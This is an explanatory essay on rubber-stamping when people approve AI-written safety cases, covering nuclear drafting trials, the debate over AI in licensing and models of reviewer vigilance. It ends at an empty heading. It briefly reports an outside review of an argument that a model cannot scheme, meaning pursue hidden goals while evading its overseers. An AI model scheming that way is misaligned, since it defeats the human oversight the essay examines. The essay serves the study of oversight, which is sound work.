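# Human Approval of AI-Written Safety Cases and the Risk of Rubber-Stamping

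## What a safety case is, who approves it and what counts as rubber-stamping

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and driverless vehicles, and the developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. Someone then uses the document to decide whether the system may go ahead. AI systems now draft safety arguments, audits and evaluation reports, so that person may be approving a text that no person wrote. If the approver does not check the draft, a mistake in it can lead to an unsafe reactor being run or an unsafe model being released.

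*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Safety cases came with a different style of regulation. A prescriptive regulator tells companies which features to build or procedures to follow, while a goal-based regulator sets the goal and lets the company choose its means, which the company must show are good enough.

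### A small example

A safety case has three kinds of parts, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define in plain terms. A claim is a statement, true or false, about some property of the system. Evidence is the test results, data or other records that establish facts. The argument is the reasoning that gets from the evidence to the claim. Here is an invented case for a driverless shuttle on a hospital campus:

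- **Top claim:** the shuttle is acceptably safe to carry passengers around the campus at up to 15 km/h.
  - **Sub-claim on detection:** the shuttle sees pedestrians in time to stop. *Evidence:* 300 braking trials with dummies.
  - **Sub-claim on backup:** if the detection computer fails, a separate brake stops the shuttle. *Evidence:* 40 tests in which engineers crashed the computer's software and the brake engaged.

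The argument is that the main hazard is hitting someone, and that the shuttle deals with this hazard by braking for people it can see and stopping when it can no longer see. It also has an unstated assumption that the brake still has power when the computer fails. The battery stayed connected in the 40 tests. If the computer and the brake share that battery, a dead battery disables both. Safety engineers call this a defeater, meaning a specific reason that would make a claim false or its support inadequate.

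Suppose an AI system drafted the document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. This bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated output left it out. For example, the draft contains nothing about the power supply, and the approver, who is following the draft's headings, never asks about it. In a commission error, a person accepts a false statement because it was in the automated output. For example, according to the draft, the 300 trials covered wet and dry roads, but the test log lists only dry ones, and the approver does not open the log.

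An approver can catch the false statement about wet roads by opening the log. To catch the shared battery, the approver has to know something about shuttles and think about how they fail, because every sentence in that part of the draft is true and would match its sources. Aviation offers a reason to worry more about omissions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. It traces the accidents to the step before, where engineers should establish that the requirements cover all the hazards. In the 737 MCAS crashes, which it uses as an example, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor.

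*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training alone does not prevent it. The paper infers from this that a log entry showing that a human accepted an item does not establish that the item is correct.

### Author, assessor and approver

A safety case involves three roles that people often confuse. The author builds the argument and usually works for the company that wants to launch the system. The independent assessor examines the argument and reports its flaws. The approver decides whether the system can launch. For the shuttle, the manufacturer's safety team might write the case, an engineer from a testing firm might assess it, and the transport authority might grant the permit. The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, describes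 the arrangement as an obligation on the company to convince a client, an independent assessor or a regulator.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe requirements for assessors' technical and organisational independence from developers, which vary with how critical the system is. But an independent assessor does not guarantee that the approver will pay attention. The assessor can find the shared battery, and the approver can still overrule the finding or never read it.

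Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. At AI companies, the developer usually writes the case for its own model and also decides whether to release it, so the roles are less separate than in older industries. Lee and colleagues propose an arrangement closer to the one in those industries, in which government bodies or accredited third parties validate a case before it is approved.

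*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while evading its overseers. The reviewers wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments for why the safety case might fail. One counter-case criticized unjustified reliance on human oversight, because AI systems may produce more output than people can realistically review, and people are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure. That objection concerned oversight of a running model, but it applies equally to someone who has to approve many AI-written safety cases.

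### What counts as rubber-stamping

Safety engineers have long called this failure "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for cases that merely confirm what everyone had already decided. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Its example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006.

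Both descriptions are recognisable, but neither gives a way to measure rubber-stamping. A more useful definition is that an approver rubber-stamps a document by approving it without checking it well enough to find a serious flaw if there were one. The main measure is then the detection rate, the share of real flaws that a reviewer finds. It has to be read together with the false alarm rate, the share of sound documents that the reviewer wrongly rejects, because a reviewer who rejected every document would score perfectly on detection.

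The approval rate is a poor measure of rubber-stamping. Suppose 50 of 1,000 safety cases contain a serious flaw. A careful approver rejects 45 of the flawed cases and 10 of the sound ones, and so approves the other 945. A second approver reads nothing and rejects 55 cases at random, which gives the same approval rate. The careful approver lets through 5 flawed cases, while the second lets through about 47.

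Speed is better evidence of rubber-stamping, though not proof. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) imagine ten verification reports that were all approved within ten minutes on a Friday afternoon. Nobody can read ten such reports in that time, so every branch of the argument that rests on them becomes suspect. A long review proves much less, because the approver may have spent the time correcting the formatting.

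Rubber-stamping also differs from justified trust. An approver who has good evidence that an author makes a serious mistake in only one document out of a hundred may reasonably decide to read lightly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says that, in general, trust should match the actual reliability of the aid. The decision can then be sound, but it rests on the author's record, and the signature adds no protection. Anyone who assumes the approver catches nine flaws in ten will believe that one approved document in a thousand is flawed, when the true figure is still about one in a hundred.

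An author's track record is evidence of reliability only if somebody really checked the documents behind it. A hundred approvals without an objection are no evidence of reliability if none of the approvers would have noticed a flaw, and an AI drafting tool could collect such approvals very quickly.

### The older dispute about arguing for safety

Engineers were arguing about whether safety cases invite this failure well before AI could draft one. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who took up the question after advising the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were proposing safety cases as a remedy. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) uses the term only for an argument that a system is safe, and her main objection is to arguing towards that conclusion. She writes in *Cost-Effective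 Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that someone can always construct such an argument and find evidence for it, whether or not the system is safe. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to prove that a system is safe will notice the evidence that favours that conclusion. Instructing an AI system to write a safety case fixes the conclusion in advance in the same way.

Leveson raised further concerns in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers. Her message is quoted in full in a reply by Rae (2014) in *NYTimes*, a thread named after a newspaper article. She wrote that reviewers suffer from the same confirmation bias as authors. Regulators cannot be expert in every kind of argument a company might submit, and she wondered whether they end up accepting arguments that only sound good. They also lack staff. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations,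 while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Few objective studies had tested whether safety cases improve safety. The worries about expertise and staff get worse when a machine can produce fluent arguments at almost no cost.

John Rushby defends structured argument in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* by replying that prescriptive standards rest on a safety argument too. A committee worked through that argument when deciding what evidence to require, but generally did not write it down. An explicit argument at least gives critics something to attack. A message in another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and that its writer saw no systematic bias in the assessors. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts more of the criticism and says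 a good case should also examine why the system might be unsafe.

Leveson answered in the *NYTimes* thread that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. That is right about whether somebody carried out a step, but it does not help in judging whether the steps were enough for this particular system. Tracy White, a practitioner in the same discussion, complained that people from prescriptive backgrounds tend to argue that a system is safe because they did x, y and z, without explaining why those steps are enough. For a new kind of AI model, deciding which steps are enough is most of the problem, because nobody has decades of accidents to base the list on.

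Neither side of the debate over safety cases has the data to settle it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend the practice and reject some objections as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only produce safety cases at the end of development. But they also call confirmation bias a credible worry and say the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander look beyond safety cases to safety activities in general. They describe activities that reassure people without teaching them anything that justifies the reassurance. An approval meeting at which nobody could have discovered the shuttle's shared battery is one example, and it can happen as easily under a prescriptive regime as under a goal-based one.

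### Where the AI sits, and what nobody has measured

AI can enter the process in three ways, and the risk differs in each.

When AI drafts a safety case and a person approves it, the approver faces both error types directly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their own system, and that automating the work might remove this benefit. If it did, the company's own staff would be less able to spot what the draft leaves out.

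When a person drafts a safety case and AI reviews it, the main danger is that the AI misses problems and its short list of comments is taken as evidence that the case is sound. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested language models as reviewers of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, and found that the models of that time could support human experts but not replace them. The models sometimes described the supporting documents as vague, probably because the researchers had not supplied those documents.

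When AI both writes and reviews a safety case, the approver sees a draft and a favourable review that may share the same blind spot. The nearest discussion of this problem comes from software. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of AI agents and warns that if one agent links a code change to the wrong issue and the programmer accepts the link without checking it, later agents will summarise the change wrongly and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. The warning concerns a proposed system and is not based on a measured error rate.

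In his 2014 message, Rae listed experiments the field could realistically run to find out which errors reviewers are good or bad at finding, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much telling them that a system is probably safe changes the result. These questions remain open for AI-written safety cases. No published study appears to have given approvers complete AI-written cases with known flaws and counted how many of the flaws they caught.

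Several kinds of evidence stand in for such a study. In some trials, experts judged hazard analyses and other safety documents drafted by AI. Mathematical models, including *The Competence Shadow* (2026), predict what should happen when a reviewer starts from a machine's analysis. Experiments measure how people check AI advice on smaller tasks, and software repositories record how programmers treat AI-written code. Sign-off records from aviation, defence, the courts and other fields show what approvers did when a signature had real consequences, though the documents they signed were seldom machine-written. Outside reviews of AI developers' own risk reports are the closest in subject matter, but few exist.

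## Trials in which AI drafted safety documents and experts read them

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government centre for nuclear research, has taken part in several trials in which an AI system drafted reactor safety documents. The main appeal of using AI is that it could save time. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues note in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2025) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, spent more than 250,000 staff hours on one application from the company NuScale. Their paper set out a plan for testing whether AI could shorten such work, and Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues reported the first results under the same title in February 2026.

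### One chapter for a hypothetical reactor

The laboratory wanted a preliminary documented safety analysis, which US Department of Energy facilities need at the design stage. This document describes the plant and its safety systems, analyses hazards and accidents, and explains how the operator will manage safety, so it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The trial covered only the first chapter, which describes the plant and summarises the safety argument. The reactor was a hypothetical gas-cooled design inside a real test building, which can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

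The drafting tool, a pre-release Microsoft product, splits the project's documents into passages and searches for the ones most relevant to each section of the chapter. A language model then writes the section from those passages. This is meant to base the text on the project's own records rather than on what the model learned in training.

The attempt only partly succeeded. Nuclear safety analysts who read the chapter found that it described boric acid control and emergency core cooling, which belong to other kinds of reactor. One analyst objected to a thermal power of 600 megawatts, thirty times the building's limit, and guessed that the figure came from gas-cooled reactors in general. The chapter also contained few numbers. Some, such as the shutdown margin (how far the reactor stays from a chain reaction when it is off), were missing because the engineers had not settled them, and others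 because they were in tables and diagrams that the software could not read. The analysts also found leftover prompt instructions and comments the software had generated about its own work.

A less conspicuous fault than these appeared when the team compared the tool with two chatbots on a single section about the plant's main structures. The design document sets a leak limit for the containment building of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool's draft gave 10,500, which no source document supports. A reader would probably have to open the design document to catch the error, because the wrong number looks like an ordinary leak rate.

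ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave the right leak rate and earned full marks for factual correctness, but its section left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in abnormal conditions. An approver who checked every number in the draft against its source would have found nothing wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned full marks on all four of the team's criteria, while the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5 out of 5.

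Much of that gap comes from the model's age. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, because the government cloud offered nothing newer. Microsoft's government service was due to retire GPT-4o a month after the report came out, and newer models have since overtaken the two chatbots as well. The trial is therefore poor evidence of how many mistakes a current model would make, though it is more useful for learning what kinds to look for.

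The tool's settings also affected what it wrote. When the team let it use passages that were only loosely relevant, it added decontamination facilities and secondary control centres to the section. Many nuclear sites have these, but the project's documents did not clearly support including them. Someone approving the finished chapter would not be able to tell which setting had produced it.

### Where the 50 percent saving comes from

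The analysts estimated that starting from the AI draft would save about half the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated", but it was a judgement. The team did not time anyone finishing the draft or writing the same chapter from scratch. The estimate also covers only the work of turning a draft into an acceptable document. The trial did not address how long an approver would need to check that document well enough to find a leak limit of 10,500.

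Under the original, stricter plan, independent analysts would score the AI's document against one that the Department of Energy had already approved, and department staff would then conduct a mock regulatory review. The February report describes no mock review, and the team had no approved document in the new template to compare with. An approved document would have shown the analysts what the chapter should contain, so they could have counted omissions.

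The plan also mentions a potential to cut both drafting time and regulatory review "by as much as 50%". In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) repeated this claim, saying that a recent study had highlighted it, and added that accuracy would improve at the same time. The plan only proposed to test for these effects.

### Error counts from a research reactor

In *From Data to Evidence*, Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear give error counts for a nearly complete safety report on a small research reactor at Idaho State University. Their system drafted 47 of the report's 53 sections in about 90 minutes. The other six concerned equipment that this reactor does not have.

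A review after the run found three repetitive sections, one of them longer than 180,000 characters. It also found six unsupported claims about equipment that the reactor lacks, which the system made because nobody had yet marked that equipment as not applicable. The paper's summary of results lists four critical factual errors, but its text describes only two sections with factual errors. One misidentified the reactor's fuel as highly enriched uranium instead of low-enriched uranium. The other omitted the fuel's unusual composition, uranium dioxide mixed into polyethylene. Depending on which count is right, between 4 and 9 percent of the drafted sections had a serious factual error. The paper does not name the language model, so this rate is hard to compare with others.

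The system has a good defence against one kind of omission. When the documents contain nothing on a required topic, the model has to insert a visible marker instead of writing around the gap. The first draft contained 201 of these markers across 28 sections. Mandelli and colleagues argue that a human author might have covered the same gaps with fluent prose, and that seems right. But the markers depend on a template of required topics, so no marker would appear if the driverless shuttle's computer and brake shared a battery and nobody had listed the power supply as a topic.

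A second defence compares each sentence with the retrieved passages and flags it if nothing similar turns up. This would probably not have caught the uranium error, because that sentence did have a source, although it was official guidance written for other reactors.

After the team adjusted its instructions and redrafted nine sections, it reported no remaining unsupported claims, but its own checks could have missed some.

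### Everstar's 208 pages in a day

The Department of Energy's March announcement was mainly about another trial, which used Everstar's tool Gordian. Gordian converted a preliminary safety analysis for the Idaho laboratory's generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application. It produced 208 pages in one day, and the department said a team typically needs four to six weeks for this task.

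No team did the conversion alongside the tool, so the comparison is between the tool's measured time and the time such work customarily takes. The comparison also excludes the time needed to check the text once it is written. At ten minutes a page, a person would need about 35 hours to check 208 pages, which is most of a working week.

The task was also narrower than writing a safety analysis. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), specialists had written the source documents, and experts wrote the tool's instructions on what each section required and how to cite. If the specialists had overlooked a hazard, a faithful conversion would have omitted it too.

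One expert evaluated the output. In its announcement, the department credited the output with "quality, rigor, and depth". A department spokesperson was more modest, telling Nuclear News that the expert found the document "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that still needs revising. The spokesperson attributed the document's gaps to its preliminary sources and said it was an advantage that the tool could point out missing or inconsistent information.

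The spokesperson also said that the tool needed refinement in distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. Suppose a coolant normally runs between 500 and 550 degrees and must never exceed 620. If a draft lists 620 as the top of the operating range, it leaves no safety margin. A reviewer who only checks that 620 appears in the source documents, without knowing what the number is for, will miss the error.

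### A safety case for Baidu Apollo

Of these studies, *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo* comes closest to testing AI on a safety case in the strict sense. Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the component of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, that predicts where other road users will go. They then asked GPT-4o to produce a safety case for the same component, five times with extensive help, including a worked example and material from their own case, and five times with almost none.

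The researchers scored each AI version by how closely its text resembled theirs, and no expert judged the results. GPT-4o could rebuild a safety case when it had most of the materials, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It could not when it had only the name of the component, and the average was 0.21.

One of the researchers' questions was whether a language model can outperform human experts, but this method cannot answer it. Versions lose marks for differing from the researchers' own, so including a hazard they had missed would lower the score and copying their mistakes would raise it. For example, their own case requires the component to predict positions with an average error of no more than 0.001 metres. One millimetre is an extraordinarily strict limit for predicting where a pedestrian or a car will be, but questioning it would have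 earned a lower score than repeating it.

Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers have not reviewed the hand-written case, and they plan a study in which people assess the AI versions.

### What the readers might have missed

The experts in the Idaho chapter trial and the Everstar trial knew they were evaluating a tool, which leads people to look for its faults. An approver with a deadline may look less hard, especially if a colleague has already tidied up the document. The colleague would probably have removed the leftover prompts and the mention of boric acid, which were the most obvious signs that the rest needed checking.

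None of the trials reports planting errors in the drafts, so the total number of errors was unknown and the share that readers found could not be measured. The Idaho team could have measured a detection rate for one error by giving ten analysts the section with the wrong leak limit and recording how many queried it. The published selection of analysts' comments does not mention the leak limit, but this is not evidence that they missed the error, since they may have read a different version of the section.

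The same problem affects the good results. Claude's perfect score means that the evaluators noticed no significant deficiency in one section, either because the draft had no errors or because its errors were too well hidden. As models improve, more drafts will earn such scores, and expert praise will become less informative unless somebody knows where the errors are. Reading the draft first may also narrow what an expert thinks to look for, a possibility that the competence shadow model addresses.

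### AI on the regulator's side

The NRC also uses AI. Basia Sall, the commission's deputy chief AI officer, credits the technology with shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, by Nakanishi, who heads a licensing branch at the commission, describes one of the tools involved. A power uprate is permission to run an existing reactor at higher output, and reviewing one involves about 120 technical areas and 17 technical branches.

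The commission built its own assistant, SimplifAI, with separate versions ("companions") for project managers and technical reviewers. The sample prompts for managers include one for a one-page, plain-language summary of the application and one for sorting each technical section into one of three bins under the commission's "graded approach", which matches the depth of a review to what is at stake. The version for technical reviewers compares an application with precedents, checks it against questions the commission has asked before, and supplies templates for the evaluation.

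Nakanishi insists in the slides that the companion must remain an assistance tool with a "human in the loop". But the sorting prompt still affects where people look. If the AI puts a section in the wrong bin and the manager accepts its explanation, the section may get too light a review, and the specialist who would have spotted a flaw may spend little time on it.

An applicant's AI could soon write the long document, and the commission's AI could write the summary that a manager reads first. The two tools could miss the same problems even if they use different models. Gordian had access to the NRC's public document archive, and the reviewers' companion relies on past applications and past questions. Both kinds of tool work best on problems that have come up before, which helps least with new reactor designs.

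### The dispute over AI in nuclear licensing

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, object to using AI to draft licensing documents at all. Their main argument is that the purpose of a licence application is to record the reasoning by which an operator came to understand a plant's risks, explored alternative designs and decided how to control the hazards. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins have a similar worry about automating safety cases in general, which is that a tool can produce the document faster without the reasoning it is supposed to record.

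The Idaho trial gives this argument some support. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues count it in the tool's favour that the team who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists, but Guerra and Khlaaf would see that as the problem. Guerra and Khlaaf make a similar complaint about a Microsoft proposal in which the user asks an AI to describe a diagram from a nuclear plant's application. They argue that anyone who needs to ask that is not qualified to work on a licence.

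They also argue that language models are too inaccurate. They cite an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o and Claude each answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and contrast this with the 95 to 99 percent reliability they say nuclear systems need. The comparison is weak because answering factual questions from memory is a different task from drafting with the design documents at hand, and the models tested are old. But the wrong leak limit shows that a model can still make errors when it has the documents.

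Their third objection is that a draft could read well and appear to comply with the rules but contain subtle errors, which automation bias would make reviewers less likely to find. They cite a March 2025 NASA review by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, which found no studies of how automation affects people's performance when they supervise this kind of work. Graydon and Lehman warned that changing the human's role "might set the human up to fail".

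Guerra and Khlaaf conclude that checking an AI draft properly would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They cite an experiment in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. That experiment used tools from early 2025 and involved no safety documents, so it is weak evidence for a prediction about reactor documents. The Idaho analysts' 50 percent figure is also weak evidence for the opposite prediction. A fair test would time the whole job, including a review careful enough to find planted errors.

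Officials at the two agencies have made statements about their own projects that bear on these objections. The Department of Energy's principle is that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". Its spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian has to cite its sources, and that it can expose inconsistencies that might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. The NRC describes its companion as a support for professional judgement. These are reasonable answers to the charge of inaccuracy, but they don't answer the objection about reviewers, because they depend on experts validating the text effectively, which Guerra and Khlaaf doubt. Effective validation will matter more if the department moves experts from drafting to refining and reviewing, as it intends to.

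### What workers say about AI-written procedures

Employers also use AI for simpler safety documents, such as instructions for isolating a machine before someone repairs it. Most of the figures in circulation come from one survey by TRADESAFE, an American company that sells workplace safety equipment. Occupational Health & Safety's *Survey Finds Errors in AI-Generated Safety Procedures* (2026) dates the survey to 6 October 2026, and Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) gives the fullest account. The company polled 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades.

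Of these workers, 36 percent said they had found faults in AI-written safety documents, such as missing steps, vague wording or outdated requirements. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such an error, most often a near miss, and 3 percent reported a serious injury. These figures rest on workers' opinions and recollections, and nobody inspected the documents or investigated the injuries. The workers were not asked the same questions about human-written procedures, so the numbers cannot show that AI made anything worse. The reported faults are plausible, however. Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026) describes a Canadian regulator's list of common errors in AI-written safety policies.

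The survey is more useful on what people believe about review. Among company leaders, 74 percent said that someone independently reviews AI-drafted safety documents before use, compared with 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) gives the last figure as the 77 percent of safety professionals who do not report an independent review. Some of that 77 percent may not have known whether there was one. But one would expect safety professionals to do the reviewing, and if they are right, many leaders are relying on reviews that do not take place.

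TRADESAFE also ran a small experiment on blame. Respondents read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake, and TRADESAFE randomly varied who had written it. When AI had drafted the procedure and nobody had reviewed it, 56 percent blamed the company's leadership or safety department for a resulting serious injury. That fell to 39 percent when someone had reviewed the AI draft but missed the mistake, compared with 49 percent when a person had written the procedure.

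## Mathematical models of reviewers who start from a machine's draft

The drafting trials do not establish the detection rate. Researchers cannot get it from mathematical models either, but they can use the models to work out what a high or low rate would lead to, and when a reviewer has any reason to look for flaws.

### Review as a screening test

An approver who separates sound documents from flawed ones is doing much the same job as a medical screening test. Call the share of drafts with a serious flaw p, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f. Out of all drafts, the approver passes p(1 − d) that are flawed and (1 − p)(1 − f) that are sound. The share of approved documents that are flawed is therefore:

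p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

We cannot work out d from the approval rate alone, as the earlier example of 1,000 safety cases showed, and the same is true of p. An organisation that approves 98 percent of its drafts may have good drafts and a perfect approver (p = 0.02, d = 1, f = 0), and then none of the approved documents is flawed. Or it may have bad drafts and a careless approver (p = 0.4, d = 0.05, f = 0), who passes the 60 percent of drafts that are sound and another 38 percent that are flawed, so 39 percent of the approved documents are flawed. Telling the two apart requires planting known errors or thoroughly auditing a sample of the approved documents.

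The detection rate, d, also depends on which flaws the drafts contain. Suppose half of the flawed drafts have an obvious mistake, like the boric acid in the Idaho chapter, which the approver catches 90 percent of the time. The other half have a subtle one, like the wrong leak limit, which the approver catches 10 percent of the time. This makes d 0.5. If a better model stops making the obvious mistakes, the flaw rate halves, but d drops to 0.1 even though the approver works as hard as before. The number of flawed documents that get through falls by only a tenth.

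### When checking pays

Suppose a check costs c, an undetected flaw costs L, a draft is flawed with probability p, and a check catches an existing flaw with probability d. Checking is worthwhile when p × d × L is greater than c. For example, if a check costs $20,000 in staff time and catches half of all flaws, and an undetected flaw costs $10 million, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.4 percent of drafts are flawed. At a flaw rate of 5 percent, each check saves an expected $250,000. At 0.1 percent, it saves only $5,000, which is less than the check costs, so a sensible approver stops checking even though an undetected flaw would still cost $10 million.

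This is no problem if the approver bears the whole loss and knows the flaw rate, because better drafts then always lower the expected total of losses and checking effort. But approvers seldom bear the whole loss. An approver who would bear a hundredth of the loss but do all the work of checking gains from it only when more than 40 percent of drafts are flawed. When between 0.4 and 40 percent are flawed, the public would want a check that the approver has no personal incentive to make.

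Faster drafting can also raise c. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which every minute spent checking one AI output delays the tasks waiting behind it. The busier the reviewers are, the riskier a draft has to look before they check it. An AI tool that produces more documents with fewer mistakes therefore weakens the case for checking each one in two ways, because reviewers are busier and each draft is less likely to contain a mistake.

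Reviewers can also choose how long to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) assumes that the chance of having found a flaw rises with time spent looking, with diminishing returns. In his example, a flaw takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and takes up ten hours if it gets through. When 10 percent of drafts are flawed, the best policy is to check each for about 12 minutes, which catches 92 percent of the flaws. When 2 percent are flawed, the best checking time is about 4 minutes, which catches 58 percent. Either way, about 0.85 percent of all documents go out with a flaw. Better drafts therefore save time but don't make the finished work safer until fewer than 0.85 percent of drafts are flawed, when the best policy is not to check at all. The final flaw rate stays exactly constant because of the assumed detection curve, and Lijo found that it drifts with other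 curves.

A reviewer who trusts the drafts too much does worse. If 10 percent of drafts are flawed but the reviewer believes only 1 percent are, checking each one for less than a minute seems best, and 8.5 percent of documents go out flawed. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers checking figures against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. Human reviewers may respond differently.

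Estimating the true flaw rate takes many audits. To be 95 percent confident that it is below 0.85 percent, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no flaws. Safety cases concern much larger losses, so they require a lower threshold and therefore more audits. A threshold of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean audits, and no industry writes that many comparable safety cases.

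In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua reaches the gloomier conclusion that a better AI can make the joint decision less accurate. His reviewer either does a full check, which always gives the right answer, or accepts the AI's answer unchecked. Suppose the reviewer thinks a full check is worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. With a useless AI, the reviewer checks everything and is always right. With an AI that is right 92 percent of the time, checking would add only 8 points, so the reviewer stops checking and is wrong 8 percent of the time. Recruiters in his experiment also put in less effort and judged less accurately with the better AI. The model differs from Lijo's mainly in making checking all-or-nothing. Safety reviews probably fall between the two models, since an approver can read one chapter closely and skim the rest.

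Reviewers may also stop checking suddenly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and check nothing. A tiny change in the worker's skill at finding errors, or in the AI's quality, can change which option is best, even for a worker who is neither biased nor careless. A manager who watches for a slow decline in care might therefore see no warning.

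### Paying reviewers to look

An organisation could try to offset reviewers' weak incentive to stay vigilant by paying them more. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rare. An organisation might therefore rationally prefer a less reliable AI.

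The bonus needed to motivate a careful review can be calculated from the checking condition by replacing the loss with the bonus. Suppose a careful review costs the reviewer $1,000 in effort and catches half of all flaws. If the employer pays a bonus for each document that is correct, the bonus has to be $20,000 when 10 percent of drafts are flawed and $200,000 when 1 percent are. The employer also has to pay it on nearly every document, because nearly all of them are correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that no payment formula avoids this problem as long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work.

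Their remedy is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If one document in ten contains a planted error, a $20,000 bonus for finding it is enough however good the AI is, and costs the employer about $1,000 per document on average. This also suits safety cases better than a bonus for accuracy because the employer knows at once whether the reviewer caught a planted error, whereas it may take years and an accident to learn that an approval was wrong.

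### Formal and real authority

Economists described rational rubber-stamping long before AI could draft documents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a subordinate studies the possible projects and recommends one. A superior who has also studied them can overrule the recommendation, but one who hasn't will approve it, because choosing blindly would probably turn out worse. In that case the subordinate has real authority, even though the superior keeps the formal right to decide.

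The superior decides how hard to study the options by weighing a little more effort against its benefit, (1 − αe)B. Here B is the value of the superior's best project, e is the chance that the subordinate knows the options, and α is the share of B that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. If α and e are both 0.5, the benefit is 0.75B. If the subordinate is better informed and wants nearly the same things as the superior, with α at 0.9 and e at 0.95, the benefit is only about 0.15B, and B would have to be five times higher to justify the same scrutiny. An approver who believes the AI is knowledgeable and well-meaning is in the second position, even if that belief is wrong.

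The uninformed superior approves because even the subordinate's favourite project is assumed to be no worse than doing nothing. That assumption does not carry over to safety, since a driverless shuttle that hits pedestrians is much worse than no shuttle. Aghion and Tirole consider a case like this in a footnote. If one of the projects would do harm, the superior can withhold approval until the subordinate supplies information showing that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A regulator who demands a safety case does the same. But this works only with what they call hard information, which the superior can verify instantly and at no cost. A sentence about 300 braking trials does not qualify until someone has checked the test log.

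They also observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to rubber-stamp a document if they get involved only when it arrives, because by then they have no time to learn enough to object. An approver who first hears of a system when they receive the finished AI draft is in the same position.

### The competence shadow

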